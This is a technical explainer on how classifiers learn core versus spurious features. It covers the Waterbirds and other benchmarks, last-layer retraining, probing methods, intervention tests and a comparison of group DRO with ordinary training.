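# What determines the quality of core features learned under strong spurious correlations

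## Core features, spurious features and the two parts of a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as a photo to a type of bird. Training a neural network as a classifier means adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. This procedure doesn't specify which property of the input the label refers to. If most waterbirds in the training photos appear in front of water, both the bird and the water predict the label "waterbird", and weights that respond to the water reduce the training error almost as much as weights that respond to the bird.

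The core feature is the property that defines the label, here the bird. A spurious feature, here the background, predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Classifiers that depend on spurious features tend to fail where the correlation does not hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case from 2018 in which networks trained to recognize pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals placed in X-ray scans.

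### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on this problem uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background (ocean or lake for waterbirds, forest for landbirds) and 5% on the other.

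Each combination of a label and a spurious feature forms a group. The groups in which the two disagree are the minority groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the following counts for the 4,795 training images. The last column adds the results of an imaginary classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Share | Background-only classifier |
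|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | all correct |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | all wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | all correct |

Correlation strength is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. For Waterbirds it is (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795, or 95%. The background-only classifier therefore scores 95% on average without any information about birds, but 0% in both minority groups. Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy in the group where a model does worst, reveals this failure even when average accuracy is high.

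A land background is a more reliable cue than a water background because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. The 95% figure does not show this difference. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 98.4% of the training images with a land background show a landbird, while 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. The 56 waterbirds on land are the smallest group and also contradict the stronger cue.

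Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the weights that minimize the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. Sorted by group, the quantity to minimize on Waterbirds is

average loss = 0.730 × L(landbird, land) + 0.038 × L(landbird, water) + 0.012 × L(waterbird, land) + 0.220 × L(waterbird, water),

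where each L is the mean loss within one group. The two minority groups together contribute 5% of the weight. (Group DRO, the best-known robust alternative, minimizes the largest of the four losses instead.)

Real networks do better than the imaginary classifier but show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Because the average was above 95%, the network could not have relied only on the background. It also classified every training image correctly, including those in minority groups, so the gap appeared only on new images.

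Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set equally between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small for stable accuracy estimates. The background-only classifier would get a plain average of 50% on this set, so they weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data. Later studies mostly do the same. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so differences of about one percentage point between high accuracies mean little.

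### Feature extractor and last layer

Most neural classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor e, which contains nearly all of the layers, turns an input x into a vector of activations e(x), called the representation. The last layer h is linear and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations. The whole classifier is h(e(x)).

A failure in the minority groups can originate in either part. Suppose, for illustration, that the representation holds just two numbers: c, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The last layer computes

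score = a × c + b × s

and outputs "waterbird" when the score is positive. In the majority groups c and s have the same sign, so any positive weights a and b give the right answer. In the minority groups the signs differ, and the larger weight wins. If b is greater than a, the classifier gets every minority example wrong even though c identifies every bird correctly. Setting b to zero repairs all of these errors without any change to the extractor.

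Now suppose that c has the wrong sign for 30% of birds, whatever the background. Setting b to zero then gives 70% accuracy in every group. No other choice of weights raises the worst group's accuracy above that, so improving it further requires a better extractor.

Low worst-group accuracy can result from a poor core feature or from a good core feature that receives too little weight. Before 2022, researchers often took it as a sign of a poor representation. Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence on Waterbirds for the weighting explanation. After ordinary training, their ResNet-50 scored 73.8% in the worst group on normal test images. When they replaced the backgrounds of the same images with uniform grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without minority examples rose from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. The networks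 had evidently learned enough about birds to classify them, but the background had overridden that information. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as the toy formula assumes.

These results come from one dataset and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They leave open how well networks retain the core feature in other settings, and which factors affect the quality of its representation: the training objective, the pretraining, the architecture, the training settings, or the strength and simplicity of the spurious feature. There is little theory on these questions. In 2025, Hill and colleagues still listed how networks come to learn both core and spurious features in ordinary training as an open question. The evidence is mostly experimental and depends on a method for examining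 the extractor separately from the last layer.

### Last-layer retraining

The usual tool is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as deep feature reweighting (DFR). It keeps the extractor fixed and fits a new last layer to data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the imbalanced training set, then discard the last layer.
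2. Take held-out examples with known groups, normally the validation set, and run them through the frozen extractor to obtain their representations. Rescale each activation to mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Balance the groups. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw random subsets of the same size from the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so a balanced subset holds 4 × 133 = 532 images.
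4. Fit a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, from the representations to the labels. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to zero. The penalty matters because the balanced set is small relative to the number of activations.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights.
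6. Attach the averaged layer to the extractor and measure test accuracy group by group.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the regression on half of the validation data, choose the strength that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on both halves.

On Waterbirds, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the background predicts the label in the training mixture and the new last layer relies on it less.

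Most of the benefit of retraining comes from the balancing in step 3. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They first suspected a subtler cause in the geometry of the representations, but their measurements did not support it.

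Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of the network from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds validation data. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer and 35.6% when they retrained all layers. A few hundred images are far too few to learn the bird feature from nothing, so the high score must come mainly from what the frozen extractor already supplies, rather than from anything the network learned about waterbirds from the held-out images.

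That makes the procedure useful for measurement as well as repair. Worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, called decoded core accuracy, indicates how well a linear layer can read the core feature from the representation, though it can miss information stored in a less accessible form. Base accuracy is the accuracy of the trained network before this retraining. If base accuracy is low but decoded core accuracy is high, this suggests that the last layer weights the features badly. If both are low, the core feature itself is more likely to be the problem. Izmailov and colleagues used this comparison in 2022 to test a series of design choices on six benchmarks, including Waterbirds.

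### The other benchmarks

Izmailov and colleagues report the group sizes below. The X-ray sizes are validation counts because the training set has no group labels.

| Benchmark | Examples in each group |
|---|---|
| CelebA | non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI, no negation word | contradiction 57,498; entailment 67,376; neutral 66,630 |
| MultiNLI, negation word | contradiction 11,158; entailment 1,521; neutral 1,992 |
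| CivilComments, no identity mentioned | neutral 148,186; toxic 12,731 |
| CivilComments, identity mentioned | neutral 90,337; toxic 17,784 |
| FMOW | Europe 34,816; Americas 20,973; Asia 17,809; Oceania 1,641; Africa 1,582 |
| Chest X-rays (validation) | no pneumothorax 10,714; pneumothorax with drain 300; pneumothorax without drain 204 |

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds. Labeling all women blond and all men non-blond would be correct on only 55% of the training images, because most women in the dataset are not blond. Blond men are the difficult group, making up 2% of the men and under 1% of the whole dataset.

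In MultiNLI the input is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often produced contradictions by negating something, so 76% of the training pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions. Only 7% of all pairs contain one of these words. Last-layer retraining also helps less on MultiNLI than on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. But MultiNLI is a harder task, and ordinary training reaches an average accuracy of only 82.8%.

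CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or neutral. The spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender, race or religion. Of the comments that mention one, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. Papers use two versions of the dataset, and their scores are not directly comparable. Izmailov and colleagues merge all identities into one attribute, which gives four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues use 16 overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities. They follow the protocol in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data. In the original *WILDS* experiments, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group.

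FMOW (Functional Map of the World) is a dataset of satellite images, each labelled with one of 62 types of building or land use. Its groups are the regions of the world, regardless of class. FMOW has no cue that a good classifier should ignore. Ordinary training puts little weight on regions with few images, and the aim is a network that works in all regions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) dates the training images to 2002–2013, the validation images to 2013–2016 and the test images to 2016–2018, and reports that Africa is generally the worst-performing region. Retraining the last layer on validation data therefore also adapts it to more recent images, so an improvement on FMOW may reflect that as well as the better balance of regions.

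The chest X-rays come from the CXR-14 dataset, and the task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Many patients with the condition already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and a network can detect the tube instead of the disease. As far as Izmailov and colleagues know, the data includes no healthy patients with a drain, so a network can rely on the drain without making errors on healthy patients. But a network that does this is worse at detecting untreated cases.

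About 95% of the X-rays are negative, which makes plain accuracy uninformative. Izmailov and colleagues instead use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive image receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. They compute it separately for patients with and without a drain and report the lower value. One of the four groups does not exist, so they could not balance the data in the usual way and retrained the last layer on all of the validation images. The gains from retraining were smaller and less consistent than on the other benchmarks, so the X-ray results are weaker evidence about the quality of the core feature.

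## How to tell whether a network has learned a core feature

Researchers use several tests of whether a network has learned a core feature, and these can give conflicting results. Some tests measure the whole network's predictions, while others fit a new classifier, called a decoder or probe, to the network's activations. A network can fail any of these tests for reasons unrelated to the quality of the core feature, and it can pass some without having learned the feature from the task.

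### Minority groups and removed backgrounds

Accuracy on the minority groups is the simplest test. The spurious feature points to the wrong class in these groups, so a network that does well on them must get its answers from something else, most likely the core feature. A low score can mean either that the network learned the core feature poorly or that it gives the feature too little weight.

Another test removes the spurious part of the input and leaves the network unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues used the grey backgrounds described above to test networks trained at different correlation strengths. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. On grey images, the groups differ only in the type of bird.

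| Training images | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% correlation | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% correlation | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

As the correlation strength rises from 50% to 100%, accuracy falls by more than 50 points on normal images but changes by at most one point on grey images.

The last row shows another weakness of minority-group accuracy. This network was trained on bird images without backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from them that water goes with waterbirds. It still scores only 75.2% on normal images, about the same as the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently cause as many errors as a spurious correlation does.

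Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the background defined the label and the bird was the spurious feature. At the three correlation strengths, worst-group accuracy was 93.2%, 77.4% and 36.1% on normal images, and 93.6%, 93.1% and 92.7% on images with the birds removed. The pattern therefore does not depend on the background being the spurious feature.

If the network still scores high after the spurious feature is removed, that is good evidence that it has learned the core feature, because it predicts with its original last layer and nothing has been fitted to balanced data. A low score is harder to interpret, because the altered images may be too unlike the training images, and a blank area can itself act as a cue, as in some datasets of paired images. The test also requires a spurious feature that can be cut out, which is easy with a pasted background but not with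 gender in a photograph of a face.

### Linear decoding, with a floor and a ceiling

Decoded core accuracy, the linear test defined earlier, is measured on unaltered inputs. A high score does not show that the network uses the core feature, or that training on the task produced that feature.

The decoder needs balanced data for the same reason the network does. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a decoder can predict it on new examples from the same distribution. It is strongly decodable if the decoder is also right when the experimenter changes the property in the input. A decoder that used only the background would pass the weak test on the original Waterbirds mixture but fail on balanced groups.

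Even on balanced data, a decoder score such as 90% means little without a baseline. The baseline is the same decoder's score on a network that had no chance to learn the core feature from the task data. One option is an untrained network with random weights, which shows how much the decoder can extract when the network has learned nothing. For a fine-tuned network, the pretrained network before fine-tuning gives a second and usually higher baseline.

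Features learned from ImageNet already give high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) cites about 88% for an ImageNet network with only its last layer retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 92.9% after fine-tuning, which is only about five points higher, so most of that score may come from ImageNet pretraining.

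Kirichenko and colleagues measured a different kind of floor on paired images, which show an easy digit in the top half and a harder object, which defines the label, in the bottom half. They trained a network on the top digits alone and then fitted a new last layer to balanced pairs. The new layer classified the bottom half with these accuracies:

- 92.5% when it showed a 7 or a 9
- 92.1% when it showed a coat or a dress
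- 61.4% when it showed a car or a truck

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Features for telling 0 from 1 evidently transfer well to other digits and to clothing, so a decoded accuracy of 92% on either of the first two tasks would not show that a network had learned the core feature, but on the third task it would be strong evidence.

The ceiling is the score of a network trained without the spurious cue. It accounts for the difficulty of the task, including wrong labels and ambiguous images. If such a network reaches only 80%, 79% under a spurious correlation is an excellent result. The floor, the ceiling and the network's score should all come from the same kind of test image. The 95.5% in the Waterbirds table is a ceiling for grey images. A fair ceiling for normal images is probably lower, since even the network trained on balanced data scored only 91.9% on them. When the floor and ceiling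 are close together, scores on the dataset show little about what the network learned.

In some experiments, Izmailov and colleagues also measure the spurious feature in the same way. For example, they fit a linear decoder to predict the background and take its worst-group accuracy. This shows whether a training method has removed the spurious feature from the representation or only reduced its weight.

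### Control tasks and nonlinear decoders

A decoder can also score well by learning the task itself. If a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible decoder with enough data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained decoders to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with the control task, so the decoder has to memorize the tag for each word.

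They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra flexibility helped almost entirely with memorization. Using fewer hidden units, penalizing large weights or training on less data could all make decoders more selective, but dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not do so consistently.

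*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes control tasks as a baseline for decoder accuracy. But they can mislead when a representation identifies each word so clearly that a decoder can easily read even randomly assigned labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a decoder that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective decoder in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. A control task for Waterbirds that gave each bird species a random label could have the same problem, because good bird features may separate the species well enough to fit many arbitrary groupings.

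Nonlinear decoders are most informative when they fail. If a flexible decoder with plenty of data cannot recover the core feature, the layer probably does not contain it. If the decoder succeeds where a linear one fails, and a control task rules out memorization by the decoder, the information is there, but in a form the network's own last layer could not have used. Hermann and Lampinen included nonlinear decoders in their 2020 experiments on shapes and colors.

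### Decoding from earlier layers

A network may compute the core feature and then lose part of it before the last layer. To test this, Hameed and colleagues collected the activations from all layers of a ResNet-50 and fitted a linear classifier to them on balanced data, with a penalty similar to the one in last-layer retraining. They then kept the activations with the largest weights and fitted a final classifier to those.

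| Dataset | Last layer only | Selected from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies averaged over five runs. The gain on CelebA is clear, but the gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs, and accuracy on Waterbirds fell. Most of the selected activations came from late layers, so the early layers contained little that the late layers didn't.

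Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, decoded each layer separately and used validation data to choose the best one. In ResNets, the best earlier layer beat the last hidden layer by 16.8 points on colored digits and by 6.3 points in the worst group of MultiCelebA, a harder variant of CelebA. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points across the datasets they tested. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 scored 94.0% from the next-to-last hidden layer and 93.9% from the last.

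Such losses seem to depend on the dataset and architecture. If the core feature can be decoded much better from an earlier layer, a poor score at the last layer does not mean that the network never extracted it. But a good score is weaker evidence of learning at earlier layers, because the first layers stay close to the raw input, which contains the core feature by definition. Each layer therefore needs its own baseline.

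### How much data the decoder needs

Two representations can give the same decoded accuracy even though one of them needs far more examples to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a number. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels of a dataset to a receiver who already has the representations. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without any compression. Both sides then fit the same decoder to these labels and use its predicted probabilities to compress the next, larger block. They refit on everything sent so far and continue until the dataset is complete. With K classes and a first block of t₁ labels, the total length in bits is

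code length = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | representation),

where the sum covers all later labels and p is the probability that the latest decoder assigned to the correct one. A label costs 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.07 bits at 0.95. If a few examples are enough to find the feature, nearly all later labels are cheap and the code is short.

Voita and Titov applied this measure to ELMo with the real and random tags of Hewitt and Liang. On the lowest layer, a nonlinear decoder was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. But the code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real tags were still much easier to learn. On the top layer, accuracy was about eight points higher on the real tags (97.3%) than on the random ones (89.4%), while the code for the random tags was six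 times as long. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) uses the same measure to test how easily a linear decoder can extract spurious features, such as negation words, from language models.

The amount of data used for decoding also matters for core features in images. With all of the held-out Waterbirds data, Uselis and Oh found almost no difference between the last two hidden layers. With 3% of the data or less, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA. A core feature can therefore be hard to find even when its decoded accuracy from a large balanced set is high.

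### Whether the network uses the feature

Decoding a feature does not show whether it affects the network's predictions. To test that, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarizes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who found the direction in which a linear decoder reads a feature, deleted it from the representation and measured the change in the model's performance. If performance hardly changes, the model was not relying on that direction.

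Decoding tests and intervention tests can give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, decoders accurately recovered the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although decoders recovered little about the count there.

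A network can contain a core feature but hardly use it, and this underweighting is not a defect in the representation. How much the classifier uses the feature becomes important after last-layer retraining, when better worst-group accuracy might suggest that the classifier now depends on the core feature alone. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) disputes this inference using evidence from medical images.

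Le and colleagues classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. In the training set, 46% of the benign images show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do. To get malignant images with patches, they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on balanced validation data.

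| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining improves the worst group from 64.4% to 85.8%, a gain of 21 points, but they measure only the group that was worst before retraining. After retraining, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch. The usual definition compares the worst group before retraining with the worst group after it, which gives a gain of 13 points.

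The patch also still affects the results. After retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions is 13 points higher with a patch than without one, and accuracy on benign lesions is 18 points higher. A classifier that simply took patches as a sign of benign lesions would do worse on malignant lesions with a patch. One possible explanation is that the pasted patches look different from the real ones and the new layer learned the difference from the validation images. In that case, the supposedly balanced data contained a new spurious feature.

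Le and colleagues base their argument mainly on activation maps, which show the image regions that contribute to a prediction. Retraining zeroed 96% of the last-layer weights for the skin images and 65% for Waterbirds, and removed many activations that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining activations responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and switched to the patch when one was present. Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that results on this dataset may not carry over to others. They also leave open whether the problem is the representation or the use of logistic regression to select from it.

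A later experiment measured the remaining dependence directly. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on paired images, with a digit as the spurious half and an object as the core half. They replaced one half at a time with the corresponding half of another image and added up the absolute changes in the output. The core share is

core share = change from replacing the core half / (change from replacing the core half + change from replacing the spurious half),

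averaged over images. It was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. A network trained without the correlation reached 95.6%. Retraining had closed less than half of the gap, which supports Le and colleagues' conclusion with a more reliable method.

Chew and Wang trace much of the problem to average pooling, the step in which many image networks average each activation over all positions in the image. Before this step, the core and spurious features activate the same units at different positions, and averaging mixes them. Chew and Wang replaced pooling with a module that weights the positions, then trained the module and the last layer on balanced data. The core share rose to 95.2%, and minority-group accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 75.6% for last-layer retraining. The layers before pooling therefore held a cleaner version of the core feature than the final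 representation did. The module did not clearly help on colored digits, where color and shape occupy the same pixels.

### The bias of the decoder

A linear decoder has preferences of its own, and these affect the reading. Most decoders include a penalty on large weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the common L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, favors directions in which the activations vary a lot. If λ is the variance of the activations along a direction and v is the influence of that direction on the decoder's score, the penalty is

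penalty = τ × Σ v² / λ,

summed over all directions, where τ sets its strength. Suppose the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1. The same influence on the score then costs 25 times as much for the bird. If the two are similarly predictive, the decoder will rely mostly on the background, even when the representation contains a perfectly good bird feature.

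Whitening removes this preference by making the activations uncorrelated, with a variance of one in every direction. Standardization removes only part of it, because it rescales each activation separately and leaves the correlations between them. Holstege and colleagues fitted decoders to data with balanced classes but unbalanced groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardization. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, possibly because negation words are not a high-variance feature.

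With group-balanced last-layer retraining, whitening gave a significant gain only on Waterbirds. Balancing already removes most of the benefit of using the spurious feature, so the penalty matters less. Still, the score changed even though the representation was identical in each comparison, so small differences in decoded accuracy between networks can come from the scale of their features instead of their quality.

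Whitening also affects what a decoder can show. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests whether changing a model's activations along a decoder's direction changes the output as expected. Decoders without a weight penalty predicted the target well but failed this test. Decoders with a squared-weight penalty, chosen by their performance under intervention, mostly passed, and they pointed in high-variance directions. Low-variance directions may therefore hold information that the model hardly uses. Whitening makes such information easier to find, which helps when checking whether the core feature is present, but a whitened decoder is weaker evidence that the network relies on the feature.

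### Absent, degraded, or present but underweighted

The following criteria combine base accuracy (here, accuracy in the worst group) with decoded core accuracy, measured against the floor and ceiling for the same task.

| State of the core feature | Decoded core accuracy | Base accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | no better than an untrained network | low |
| Degraded | above that floor but clearly below the ceiling | usually low |
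| Present but underweighted | close to the ceiling | clearly below decoded accuracy |

A feature is "absent" if a linear decoder cannot read it from the vector that the last layer receives. It may still be recoverable from an earlier layer or with a nonlinear decoder. A pretrained network must also be compared with the second floor, its decoded accuracy before fine-tuning. If the accuracy is the same after fine-tuning, the feature is present but fine-tuning did not improve it. If the accuracy is lower, fine-tuning has suppressed the feature, which counts as degradation even when the remaining score is high. Differences smaller than the variation between training runs are not enough to change a network's category.

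## Six benchmarks: ordinary training against group DRO

If robust training improves the core feature itself, its advantage over ordinary training should remain after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on the six benchmarks, mainly with group DRO. Group DRO's large advantage in worst-group accuracy almost disappeared once they retrained every network's last layer.

### The group DRO objective

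Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss under the worst of several possible test distributions. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, these distributions are all the possible mixtures of the training groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture is worse than the single group with the highest loss. Training therefore only has to minimize

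max over groups g of [ L(g) + C / √n(g) ].

L(g) is the mean training loss in group g, n(g) is the number of training examples in that group, and C is a constant that the experimenter tunes. Because the objective takes the maximum over groups, only the group with the highest total affects it at any moment.

The second term corrects for overfitting. Networks memorize small groups more easily than large ones, so a low training loss on a small group predicts a low test loss less reliably. In one network trained with group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. With C = 2, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smaller group's training loss must therefore be about 0.23 lower than the larger group's for their adjusted losses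 to be equal.

Tuning C raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At C = 4, accuracy on Waterbirds rose for the small groups and fell for the large ones. The term containing C would have no effect in ordinary training, because it would add an amount to the average loss that doesn't depend on the network's weights.

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

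1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the group's q by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's q.

Groups with high losses gradually gain influence. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's, the first group's weight grows by 65% relative to the second's after 100 updates of each. Earlier versions switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

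Researchers still use group DRO. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies it as the last stage of training, after a stage meant to make the representation insensitive to backgrounds. The group weights stay equal for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) because group DRO is sensitive to random initialization and noisy minority examples early in training.

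### Reweighting by class and by group

Izmailov and colleagues included two simpler methods in the comparison. Class reweighting draws examples from every class equally often, and group reweighting draws them from every group equally often.

On Waterbirds, class reweighting raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%. But the minority groups still supply 5% of the examples, so the correlation strength stays at 95%. Group reweighting gives each group a 25% share, which removes the correlation. Each photo of a waterbird on land then appears about 62 times as often as each photo of a landbird on land.

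Group reweighting keeps the weight on each group fixed, while group DRO keeps shifting weight toward the groups with the highest losses. If the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

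In their experiments, group reweighting came close to group DRO on the image datasets but failed on MultiNLI:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

These are worst-group accuracies in percent, with the weight penalty and stopping time tuned for each method. On MultiNLI, group reweighting apparently overemphasized the rarest group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports better results for simple balancing, which was competitive with specialized methods on four common benchmarks and trained faster.

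### Results before and after retraining

Izmailov and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW; a DenseNet-121, another image network, for the X-rays; and BERT, a language model, for the two text datasets. All the models started from pretrained weights. Ordinary training and the two reweighting methods used the same default settings. For group DRO, the researchers searched over C, the learning rate and the weight penalty, and kept the run with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

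The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent before and after last-layer retraining. For the X-rays, it shows the lower of the two AUC values, multiplied by 100. "Early-stopped" networks come from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and the others from the last epoch.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Class reweighting | Group reweighting | Group DRO, last epoch | Group DRO, early-stopped |
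|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 → 91.1 | 65.4 → 90.4 | 67.7 → 91.3 | 68.5 → 88.2 | 90.7 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 → 89.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 66.3 → 90.4 | 90.6 → 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 → 41.6 | 30.5 → 40.9 | 31.2 → 41.1 | 30.2 → 40.3 | 33.1 → 42.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.8 → 71.6 | 71.3 → 72.5 | – | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 → 72.6 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 70.1 → 71.8 | 73.5 → 73.3 |
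| CivilComments | 61.0 → 78.8 | 63.4 → 78.5 | 73.5 → 79.3 | 70.6 → 80.2 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

Before retraining, early-stopped group DRO leads ordinary training by an average of 19.1 points on the five benchmarks where both are available. After retraining, the average difference is 0.1 points. Group DRO still leads by 1.7 points on CelebA, 0.9 on FMOW and 0.7 on MultiNLI, but trails by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CivilComments.

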